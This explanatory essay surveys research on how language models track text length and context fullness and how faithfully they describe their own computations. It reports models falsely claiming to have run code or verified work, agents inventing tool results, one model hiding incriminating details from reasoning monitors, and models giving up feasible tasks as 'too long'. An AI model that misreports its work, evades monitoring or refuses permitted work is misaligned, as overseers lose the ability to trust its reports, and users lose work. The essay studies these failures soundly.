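Although a line break can depend on a single character, the model can be off by five characters and still get most decisions right, because a line can break only between words and most gaps between words are far from the edge. In the "aluminum" example, the model has 20 characters to spare when it adds "13,", 15 when it adds "also" and 8 when it adds "called". Only "aluminum" is close to the limit, at one character too long.

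If we assume that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five characters, the chance of a wrong decision is:

- practically zero with 20 characters to spare;
- about 0.1% with 15 to spare;
- about 5% with 8 to spare;
- about 42% when the word is one character too long.

A count with errors of this size would round to the right number only about 8% of the time. A model that reported this count would almost always misstate the number of characters in the line. It would still break most lines correctly, because an error affects a line break only if it moves the word across the edge.

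The five-character figure probably understates how precise Haiku's count is when it decides whether to break a line. The figure comes from the first two layers and covers all counts up to 150, including the large ones, which the model tracks less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues found that the count becomes more precise over the next layers, and the boundary heads add detail near the end of the line. This may be why the model gave the break before "aluminum" a probability of 0.79, when a count as rough as the five-character figure suggests would have put it close to 0.5.

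### Using a width and stating it

The model could still misreport a precise count, because it also has to turn a position on the curve into a word such as "fifty". Predicting a line break doesn't require this step. The boundary heads pass on how close the edge is, and later layers use that to raise or lower the probability of a newline.

The count does influence some explicit answers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about which of two texts was shorter, and inserting @@ into one of them misled the model here too, whichever order the choices came in. If the part after the @@ was longer than the other text, the model correctly chose the other text as shorter, which suggests it was measuring from the @@ instead of from the beginning. The model's statements about length can therefore rely on some of the same mechanisms as its line breaks and share their errors, although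 a model can compare two lengths without putting a number on either.

The closest test of a number comes from a newer model and looks at its hidden states. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before applying the model's output step, the new lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Jₖ, which describes how a small change after layer k affects the model's final hidden states, at that position and later ones, on average over 1,000 prompts:

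score of token t after layer k = wₜ · norm(Jₖhₖ)

A high score means the hidden state tends to make the model produce the token at some point, even if it isn't about to do so now.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed words such as "length" in the earlier layers and then "forty", with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty" also among the candidates. So the model represented the width in a form close to words, though with some uncertainty. Forty is a favourable case because round numbers are common in ordinary text. Without the instruction to count, the right number almost never appeared.

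Despite that last result, the model may still be tracking the width. In another experiment from the same work, the model continued a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, the word appeared as the model read the passage, and the model answered correctly. The model used the grammatical category in both cases, but put it into a reportable form only when asked about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the unreported part to the brain's control of posture and breathing, which we cannot observe in ourselves.

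Line width may work the same way, with an automatic count that guides the breaks and a number the model produces when asked to report it. But none of these studies tests whether a model can correctly state the width it uses to place its line breaks. The silent-counting experiment reads the number from the hidden states before the model has said anything, and it does not show whether that number comes from the curve that controls line breaks.

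To test whether a model can report the line width it tracks, researchers could have it continue wrapped text and then, in a copy of the same context, state the width without reasoning first. A correct answer would not show that the model drew on the width it had encoded, because it could measure the lines again when it reads the question or guess a common width such as 80. The researchers would also have to shift the encoded width, as Gurnee and colleagues shifted the character count, and check whether the line breaks and the stated width change together. If only the breaks changed, the stated width would have to come from something other than the encoded width.

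## How long is this text? Estimates of output and context length

The character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines resets after every line break, so it rarely has to go far above a hundred. Writing a 300-word summary is harder because the model has to track length over several paragraphs and, if it then reports the length, express it as a number.

Models often misjudge the length of a text in tokens, although this ought to be the easiest kind of length for them to measure. A model receives one token at each position, so it can count tokens without any information about their spelling.

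### Judging a finished text

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three open models with four to eight billion parameters summarise US government reports in 100 to 400 tokens. They collected 1,000 summaries, gave each back to the model that wrote it, and asked how many tokens it contained. All three models made larger errors on longer summaries, and the same was true when they were asked to count words or sentences.

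Because the error is measured in tokens, it should grow somewhat as texts get longer. A model that is always 20% off will be 20 tokens off at a length of 100 and 80 tokens off at 400. The trend shows that models are estimating length rather than counting, but it doesn't show that their percentage error grows with length.

One of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was much better at estimating words than tokens, even though counting words also requires working out which tokens begin a new word. This is probably because people often give the length of a text in words and almost never in tokens, so the training text contains far more examples of word counts. Having written the summary probably didn't help the model much, since it received the summary as ordinary text in a new prompt.

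Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, tested models' handling of length on English passages of 5 to 254 words, and on Chinese and Korean passages measured in characters. They built the English passages from neighbouring entries in a word list, so the content gave no clue to the length. One task combines counting the words in a passage with writing a passage of an exact length, and its score does not separate the two. In another, the model has to order three passages by length when the lengths differ by about 10%.

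| Correct (%) | Count words or write to an exact length | Order three passages by length |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| o3 | 93.7 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 77.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3 | 24.7 |

Random ordering would be right one time in six, or 17%, so GPT-4.1 did only a little better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at ordering passages than at the exact task. With passages of around 200 words, an estimate can be several words off and still give the right order, but the exact task allows no error. OpenAI's o3 came close to the human scores. It can number the words one by one because it reasons in writing before it answers, but DeepSeek-R1 can do that too and still got nearly half of the exact answers wrong.

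### Giving the model a running count

Xiao and colleagues argue that models miss length targets because they can't tell how much they have written. To test this, they used a program that pauses the model after each sentence, counts the tokens so far with the model's own tokenizer, and adds a short tag with the total to the text before the model continues. The prompt explains what the tags mean.

The table shows the results for summaries with a target of 100 to 400 tokens.

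| | Average error without count (tokens) | Average error with count (tokens) | Within 10 tokens of target, without count (%) | Within 10 tokens of target, with count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 108.7 | 33.9 | 5.9 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 | 61.3 | 11.9 | 21.4 |

The count cut the average error by more than half in the two larger models. Some error is bound to remain, because the model gets the count only at the end of a sentence and can hardly stop halfway through the next. Qwen3-4B came within 10 tokens of the target nearly twice as often as before, but its average error rose slightly, so it must have missed by more in other cases. Qwen3-4B's average error fell to 26 tokens when the prompt also contained a worked example.

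This is fairly good evidence that a lack of length information was part of the problem. But the tags also signal that there is a target, which may help by itself. Inserting wrong counts would separate the two effects, because the summaries' length should shift with the false numbers if the counts themselves matter.

A count can also distract the model from the content. On open-ended questions, the count did not reduce Qwen3-8B's average error in tokens (59.8 without it and 61.0 with it), and the quality score another model gave the answers fell from 7.83 to 6.78. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes pursued the target length at the expense of the answer. They then trained it on answers containing the counts, which reduced the error to 16.4 tokens and raised the quality score to 8.01.

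### How much is left to write

Hidden states contain a rough estimate of how much text is still to come. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1-8B. One kind of probe uses the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict how many tokens the answer will have. The other uses the hidden states at each token of the answer to predict how many tokens remain.

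Merzouk and colleagues compared the first probe with the best constant guess, which is the median answer length in each dataset. On ordinary questions, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the constant guess. For LLaMA on school mathematics problems, the probe was off by 42.3 tokens on average and the constant guess by 58.7.

No probe could get this error down to zero, because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so the length of an answer isn't fixed in advance. When LLaMA answered the same problem ten times, each answer differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average. By that measure, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement. But a simple formula based on the length and vocabulary of the question achieved about half of the probe's improvement, so part of what the probe reads may just be the type of question.

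A further, stricter comparison for the second probe takes the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for every token written. The table gives the average errors for LLaMA, in tokens.

| | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Exam questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 70.2 | 151.2 | 172.5 | 61.1 |
| Countdown from the first prediction | 44.0 | 123.3 | 123.3 | 60.9 |
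| Probe at every token | 36.6 | 109.9 | 123.6 | 50.1 |

The second probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 13 of them it beat the countdown by more than one token. So the hidden states usually pick up new information about the remaining length as the answer develops. Merzouk and colleagues also ran a kind of control that the letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues lacked. A probe trained on shuffled lengths had an error of about 67 tokens on the school problems, barely better than the constant guess.

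The estimate can also go up. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, it rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to correct themselves. It hardly changed at comparable positions without the word. However, the probe may have learned to react to the word itself, since "Wait" tends to come before a long stretch of reasoning.

None of this shows that the model uses the estimate. Pushing LLaMA's hidden states along the probe's direction at one layer changed its average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength of the push. But Merzouk and colleagues chose that layer after trying three, and they did not check whether pushing in a random direction would have a similar effect.

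These findings also don't mean that the models in the summary experiment had the right length inside them and misreported it. That experiment asked about text that was already written, whereas the probes predict the length of text that doesn't exist yet, and they are off by dozens of tokens. Probes trained on answers that count up or down to a number never beat the constant guess on ordinary answers, so there is no single length signal that works everywhere.

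One can also ask a model directly how long its response will be. Merzouk and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zangwei Zheng and colleagues that did this so that a server could schedule its work accordingly.

### How full the context is

An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task, has to keep track of much more text than a summary contains. Its context has a maximum size, called the context window. Anthropic counts everything in a request towards this limit, including instructions, images, documents and tool results, and the largest windows hold a million tokens. An agent that misjudges how full its window is may run out of space mid-task or throw away material it still needs.

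The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 test of what models know about themselves and their situation, included token-counting tasks. The same text can have different token counts in different models because their tokenizers differ. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C" takes about 13 tokens in most of the models tested and about 25 in Anthropic's Claude models. A model that learned typical token counts from texts about other models could therefore misjudge its own by about a factor of two.

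Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *Context Language Models* because their system lets a model edit its own context as if it were a file, and the model has to detect when space is running short. They gave three models the same 50 inputs of various lengths and asked how many tokens the context contained. On long inputs, the models repeatedly gave the same few answers, such as 6.2K, 9.8K and 10.4K tokens. Claude 4.6 Sonnet tended to underestimate, and GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths.

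A model that gives the same figure, such as 9.8K, for inputs of different lengths has not measured them. Shao and colleagues suspect that the recurring figures come from token counts the models saw in training. A precise figure is therefore not evidence of an accurate estimate.

Shao and colleagues also placed a hint a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input, giving the token count up to that point. The hints improved the estimates, and later hints helped more. Much of this improvement is simple arithmetic. If a hint in a 10,000-token input gives the count as 7,500, the model has only 2,500 tokens left to estimate, and even repeating the hint would give an answer just 25% too low. The improvement shows that models use a correct number when they get one, but not that they became better at judging length. In most of their other experiments, they had the software remind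 the model to edit its context 2,048 tokens before it reached the limit.

### Giving up because the answer seems too long

A wrong estimate can change what a model does. In 2025 Cognition rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it estimated that its context was nearly full. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) adds that it summarised its work aggressively near the end. Anthropic had advertised the model as able to track its available tokens, so a model with that feature can evidently still get the number wrong.

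Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". The name describes a pattern in what the model writes and does, and is not evidence that the model feels anxious.

Igbinedion and colleagues studied the pattern with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of a complete answer is known in advance. The researchers gave six models puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and used other language models to flag reasoning in which a model wrote that the answer would be too long to print.

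Igbinedion and colleagues attribute 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to giving up because the model said the answer was too long, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After allowing for the model and the number of disks, they found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a statement. Part of that gap follows by definition, since a model that declares the answer too long and stops can't be right. Correct answers with such a statement were 54% longer than those without, but on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, they were shorter.

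Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to wrong estimates. When a model had written that the answer was too long, it overestimated the number of tokens in its solution by about 24%, and otherwise it underestimated the number by 19%. However, they collected these estimates afterwards, by showing the model its finished solution and asking how many tokens it contained. This is much the same test as the one with the summaries, and it can't show what the model expected before it gave up. Giving up could even have caused the difference. A model that stops early leaves a short answer, and if its guesses lean towards middling values, they will be too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

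The model's objection was also correct in some cases. Igbinedion and colleagues state that every solution fits within the models' output limits, but by their own figures, the solution to the largest puzzle does not.

| | Tokens for 10 disks (1,023 moves) | Tokens for 12 disks (4,095 moves) | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | about 26,000 | about 102,000 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking | about 13,000 | about 53,000 | 60,000 |

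At 12 disks, the Claude models could not have printed the full solution. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 could have done so only with very little reasoning, if reasoning counts towards the limit. At 10 disks, all four models had plenty of room, so refusing because of length was a mistake. So whether a model's claim that an answer is too long is accurate depends on its tokenizer and its limit, and the model may lack information about either.

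Training can change this behaviour. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number. At seven disks, the rate of such complaints fell from 63% to 34%. At five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, whereas training on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, lowered it to 46.7%. The gain is only about two puzzles out of 30, so the drop from unfiltered training is the clearer result. Complaints may have fallen only because the model learned not to write them down.

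### When an agent needs a counter

An agent should have a counter whenever a decision depends on a length that the surrounding software can measure exactly. This applies to word limits, the space left in the context and the cost of a long task. The experiments with summaries and hints show that models do better when they receive the count. A request for a brief answer doesn't need a counter, because a rough estimate is good enough.

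The experiments also suggest how to build a running count. It should use the same unit as the limit and appear close to the point where the model has to decide, because the later hints worked best. If the limit is strict, the software should also enforce it, since models with a running count still missed their targets by more than 20 tokens on average.

Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a test feature for several of its 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, provides such a counter for agents. The developer sets a number of tokens for the whole task, and the model sees a running countdown. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a budget of about 100,000 tokens goes through three requests:

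1. It spends 5,000 tokens on reasoning and a request to a tool, which leaves 95,000.
2. The tool's result adds 2,800 tokens and the model spends another 4,000, which leaves 88,200.
3. A second result adds 1,200 tokens and the final report takes 6,000, which leaves 81,000.

The program sends the full history again with each request, but the countdown subtracts each piece of text only once. An agent could hardly work this out from its context alone, because the rule is in the software, not the text.

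A countdown shows how many tokens are left but not how many a task will need. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model would have to multiply the number of moves by the tokens per move and compare the result with the countdown. A program could do this too, but most tasks have no such formula, so the model has to make its own forecast. A visible countdown might also encourage a model to finish early, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. One could test this by giving agents the same task with the same real limit and varying only the number they see.

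### Text that is no longer there

Models also make errors about their context that are unrelated to tokens. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer programs. The benchmark scored answers with F1, which falls when a model overlooks a deleted line or names one that is still there.

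Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on average with reasoning and 66.9% without it, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on the program changes. But when Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into the documents instead, three of the models scored almost perfectly at finding them in the poems and at least 86% in the program changes.

The tokenizer treats both tasks alike, so it can't explain the difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention does, because an inserted line occupies positions the model can attend to, while a deleted line leaves none in the copy. To test this, they marked each deletion with "<missing line>". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on program changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%.

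This supports their explanation, but the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. Even with the marker, the model still has to find the matching place in the original and copy the right line, and it often failed. Reasoning helped less than the marker did. It raised two models' scores by about 8% and used some 8,000 additional tokens per document, more than both versions of the document combined.

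A counter would be of limited use here because it could show that the copy is 12 lines shorter than the original, but not which lines are gone. A program that compares the two versions line by line can find the missing lines exactly, as long as the original still exists. An agent that trims its own context may not have kept the original, and nothing in the remaining text shows that anything is missing. The experiment with markers suggests that software should leave a note wherever it or the agent removes a passage.

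## What models say about how they reached an answer

On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three. Landymore recounts that the model offered to go through the word, spelled it correctly letter by letter, and then counted three e's again. When Husk objected that there are four, it repeated "three" several times. At one point it replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered that the count was still three. It had also told him that it ran on GPT-6, which OpenAI had released ten days earlier. An OpenAI employee replied that ChatGPT Voice still used an older model, GPT-Live-1. This model can pass hard questions to a stronger one, but it did not do so in the video.

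The conversation contains a wrong count, a refusal to revise it and a false claim about identity. Hidden letters could explain the wrong count until the model had spelled the word, but they could not explain the refusal or the false claim.

### Three errors about "seventeen"

GPT-Live-1 may not receive text tokens. If it doesn't, tokenization can't explain even the wrong count. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. That language model received tokens, as in a typed chat. GPT-Live-1 processes sound continuously while it talks, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes it as "speech in, speech out".

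Pronunciation can also obscure how many letters a word has. The last two e's of "seventeen" make a single sound, so the word has four e's but only three vowel sounds. This might be where the answer "three" came from, but this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why GPT-Live-1 answered "two" when Husk asked the same question in July, as Dellinger reports.

Once the model had spelled the word aloud, its output contained each letter separately, so missing letters could no longer explain the error. It may have failed to count the letters it had just listed. Or its first answer may have outweighed them, with each further "three" in the context making the next one more likely. Something similar happened in the "strawberry" transcript, where a reasoning model kept returning to two. We can't tell from the video which explanation is right. A simple test would be to start a new conversation that contains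 the spelled letters but not the earlier answer.

The claim about GPT-6 is unrelated to letters. A model can state its own name reliably only if its training or instructions supplied the name. ChatGPT Voice complicates this because it uses two models. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* describes a voice model that handles the live audio and a backend model that does the reasoning. The backend was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI promised to switch to newer models as it released them. If the backend was GPT-6 by September, the statement was true of the backend the system could have called but not of the voice model that was speaking. Either way, a user can't find out which model produced an answer by asking the system.

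### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

When a model answers in a single forward pass, the only record of its method is in its hidden states. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared such a record with the model's own account. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9, but they found that it had used a different method.

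| | What Haiku described | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A memorised combination: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
| Size of the sum | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | About 36 plus about 60 is about 92 |
| Answer | Write the 9 in front of the 5 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 |

The model works out the last digit and the estimate in parallel, and neither step needs a carry. It can then reach 95 because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. Haiku's account is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the carry in that account doesn't match the model's computation.

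To establish this, the researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the small networks in Haiku's layers, made up of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active, to find out what the features do in arithmetic. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Finally, for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they traced which features activated which others, working back from the answer to the two numbers. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

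The substitute only approximates Haiku, so a graph is a hypothesis about the real model. To test this one, the Anthropic team changed features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. This doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The better evidence is that disturbing the last-digit features left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry, which comes from the ones. (The interventions were not always so tidy. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.)

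The last-digit feature also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 in the conversation and found the same set of features as for the bare sum. This suggests that Haiku uses the shortcut in both cases, rather than switching to the school method when it talks to a person.

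The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute doesn't capture all of the model's computation, so it could miss a weak carry. They traced how the model produced its answer, which showed that its explanation was wrong, but they didn't trace how it produced the explanation.

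Other models also handle the last digit separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons that work independently on the units, tens and hundreds, and they could change a chosen digit of the answer by intervening on these groups. These groups exist both in models that read a long number as one token and in models that read it digit by digit, so tokenization doesn't explain them. However, a group of neurons for the tens is not the same as a rough estimate of the whole sum, and the details may differ between models.

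### Why the model mentions a carry

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training made 95 more probable after "36+59=" and favoured any arrangement of features that achieved this. The model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, usually by describing carrying. Ordinary training never compares the model's explanation with its computation, so the model is most likely to describe carrying, whatever happened inside it.

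The model also needs very little information to write such an explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that a self-explanation comes from further forward passes whose input includes the answer, and that nothing guarantees these passes use the computation that produced it. They could use it, since attention can reach the hidden states at earlier positions. But anyone who sees "36 + 59" and "95" can write out the school method without knowing how somebody else got the result, and the model may be doing the same.

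A newer model's answer to the same question would be weak evidence, because its training text may describe this experiment. Developers could also train models on accurate descriptions of how they work, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether this makes their explanations more faithful.

### Reports of work that never happened

Checking a model's claim that it added two numbers by carrying the one requires looking inside the model. A claim that it ran a program is easier to check, because the software that runs programs can keep a log.

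In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a report on an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented detail.

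OpenAI's system removed the model's reasoning from the context after each answer, so when a user then asked how it had found a number, the model could no longer read that reasoning. Transluce suggested this as one of several possible causes. It would explain why the model couldn't give an accurate account, but not why it gave a false one instead of saying that it didn't know.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared the answers of 13 agents with logs from simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of cases. The surrounding software caused much of this. An agent was supposed to write a request to a tool, receive the result and then answer, but the software let it write the request and the final answer together. When an agent did this, the software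 accepted the answer and never ran the request. The model had predicted the tool's result, as it predicts any other text.

Gurram's agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates don't apply to the systems of late 2026. The invented results were also a problem for human annotators, who had a description of each task but not the correct values. Gurram's checking program disagreed with a panel of three annotators in 18 cases, and in eight of them the agent had described a believable result without running any tool.

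Newer models still make false reports. In its July 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes a case in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, the model found that the script had inserted the known result, which the integral had never produced. OpenAI estimated from simulated ChatGPT conversations that the new model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

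OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading final reports, including false claims of verification, four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol left this unmentioned ten times as often as Astra did. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke misleading reports, and ran both tests without its usual instructions against such behaviour. The ratios therefore show that Astra improved on Sol, but not how often users receive a false report.

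### Does the model use a check when it has one?

Models sometimes make false claims that they could easily have checked. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables of candidates, each missing one important entry. Under the instructions, a missing entry meant "unknown", the model could not make assumptions, and it could look the entry up with a single request. Gemma 4 made the request in all 512 of its responses. Qwen3-32B usually did too, but in 33 of 512 responses it presented an answer as established without having the evidence. In one of those 33, the model noted in its reasoning that the missing entry could change the result, then treated the entry as a "no".

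Bronder replayed each of the 33 cases with three different replies from the lookup tool:

- a value that undermined the answer, after which the model withdrew all 33 claims;
- a value that supported the answer, after which it kept all 33;
- a reply of the same length that contained no value, after which it changed none.

Supplying the missing information corrected every unsupported claim, while another turn of conversation corrected none without it. The tasks were artificial and only one of the two models made the error, but the result suggests that a user who doubts a model's count should give it the output of a counting program instead of asking "are you sure?".

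Access to the correct information does not always prevent a false report. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed AI agents that traded with each other in a long simulation. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in a ledger. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Timing and relevance may explain why this result differs from Bronder's. Bronder's tool returned the one missing value just before the model answered, whereas a trading agent had to connect a claim with something it had read earlier.

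The agents also made 70 false claims about deliveries of goods. They had no tool to check deliveries, but they had taken part in those transactions and could keep notes. The researchers can't tell whether the agents had lost track of their own actions or misrepresented them.

### What a stated method is evidence of

A model that describes a method can at least produce a description that fits its answer. This is weak evidence about the computation that took place, but the description may still help to predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had other models predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question. These predictions were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate when the predicting models saw the model's explanation of its original answer. Some explanations failed badly, though. One model explained its choice about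 whether to swerve to avoid pedestrians, then made a choice that contradicted this explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

This finding is compatible with the addition study, because an explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model gets them. Haiku's account correctly predicts that 36 + 58 is 94, since carrying and estimating give the same answer when both work. But the two methods would fail on different sums. Someone using the school method can't forget a carry in 31 + 42, because there isn't one. A model that estimates this sum at 67 and computes that the last digit is 3 would answer 63, which is closer to 67 than the correct 73. A developer who believed Haiku's explanation would look for errors in sums that involve carrying and could miss this one.

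The explanation is still a sound argument that 36 + 59 is 95, and a student can check each step even though the model reached the answer another way. But finding out why a model failed, or whether it considered something it didn't mention, requires a record of how it reached its answer, which a sound argument alone doesn't provide.

### When written steps deserve more trust

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can influence it, which makes them better evidence, but their order alone does not show that they did. In another example from the addition study, a user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five. Lindsey and colleagues traced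 the 0.8 back to the user's 4, so the model had chosen the intermediate value to fit the result. A comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about the study, compares this with how Haiku writes rhymes, by picking the last word of a line first and then finding words that lead up to it.

Written steps deserve the most trust when the model could not have reached the answer without them. If a model can't compare two long counts in one pass but succeeds after writing out its work, the writing must have helped. It may not have helped in the way the words describe, so a researcher should also change one of the steps and see whether the answer changes accordingly. A model can add 36 + 59 in one pass, so any steps it writes for that sum may have played no part in finding the answer.

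Even reasoning steps that contribute to the answer can leave things out. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked with broken tools, it wrote in its reasoning that they were unavailable and sometimes that it planned to say so, yet its final answer could still present unverified work as done. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the false claim. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but it makes the absence of incriminating details in a newer model's chain of thought less reassuring.

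Nobody needs to rely on a model's reasoning to check its claim that it ran a program, opened a file or searched the web. The software that carries out these actions can record them, and a developer can show that record next to the answer.

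## Whether a model knows itself better than an outside observer does

Software can log whether a model ran a program, but it doesn't log whether the model was unsure of an answer or meant to use a particular word. Researchers have to check claims about such things against the model's hidden states. They also have to rule out a lucky or educated guess, since a model can make many true statements about itself that anyone could work out from the same text.

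### Two standards for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a model's description of an internal state has to meet.

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried a 1 when adding |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have been too | "I am a transformer-based language model", repeated from training |
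| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written | A model rereads its odd replies and concludes that somebody has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words | Researchers stimulate "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Lindsey's experiments do not demonstrate the fourth condition directly. Instead, Lindsey asks the model questions such as whether it detects an unexpected thought. Stimulating a word can be enough to make it appear in an answer, but it is not enough to make the model answer "yes".

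In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a model as introspecting only if its way of finding out about an internal state is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

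The two standards can give different results. Suppose a model receives a question in French and reports that it is about to answer in French. The report may come from an internal plan and meet all of Lindsey's conditions, but it doesn't show privileged access, because an observer who reads the question would make the same prediction. Privileged access also depends on how one measures the resources the observer needs. A linear probe takes almost no computation to run, but a researcher needs access to the hidden states and many labelled examples to train it.

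### Guessing the sampling temperature

The argument over definitions began with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If z is a token's score after the last layer and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). For two tokens whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 55 times as probable as the other at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as probable at 1.5.

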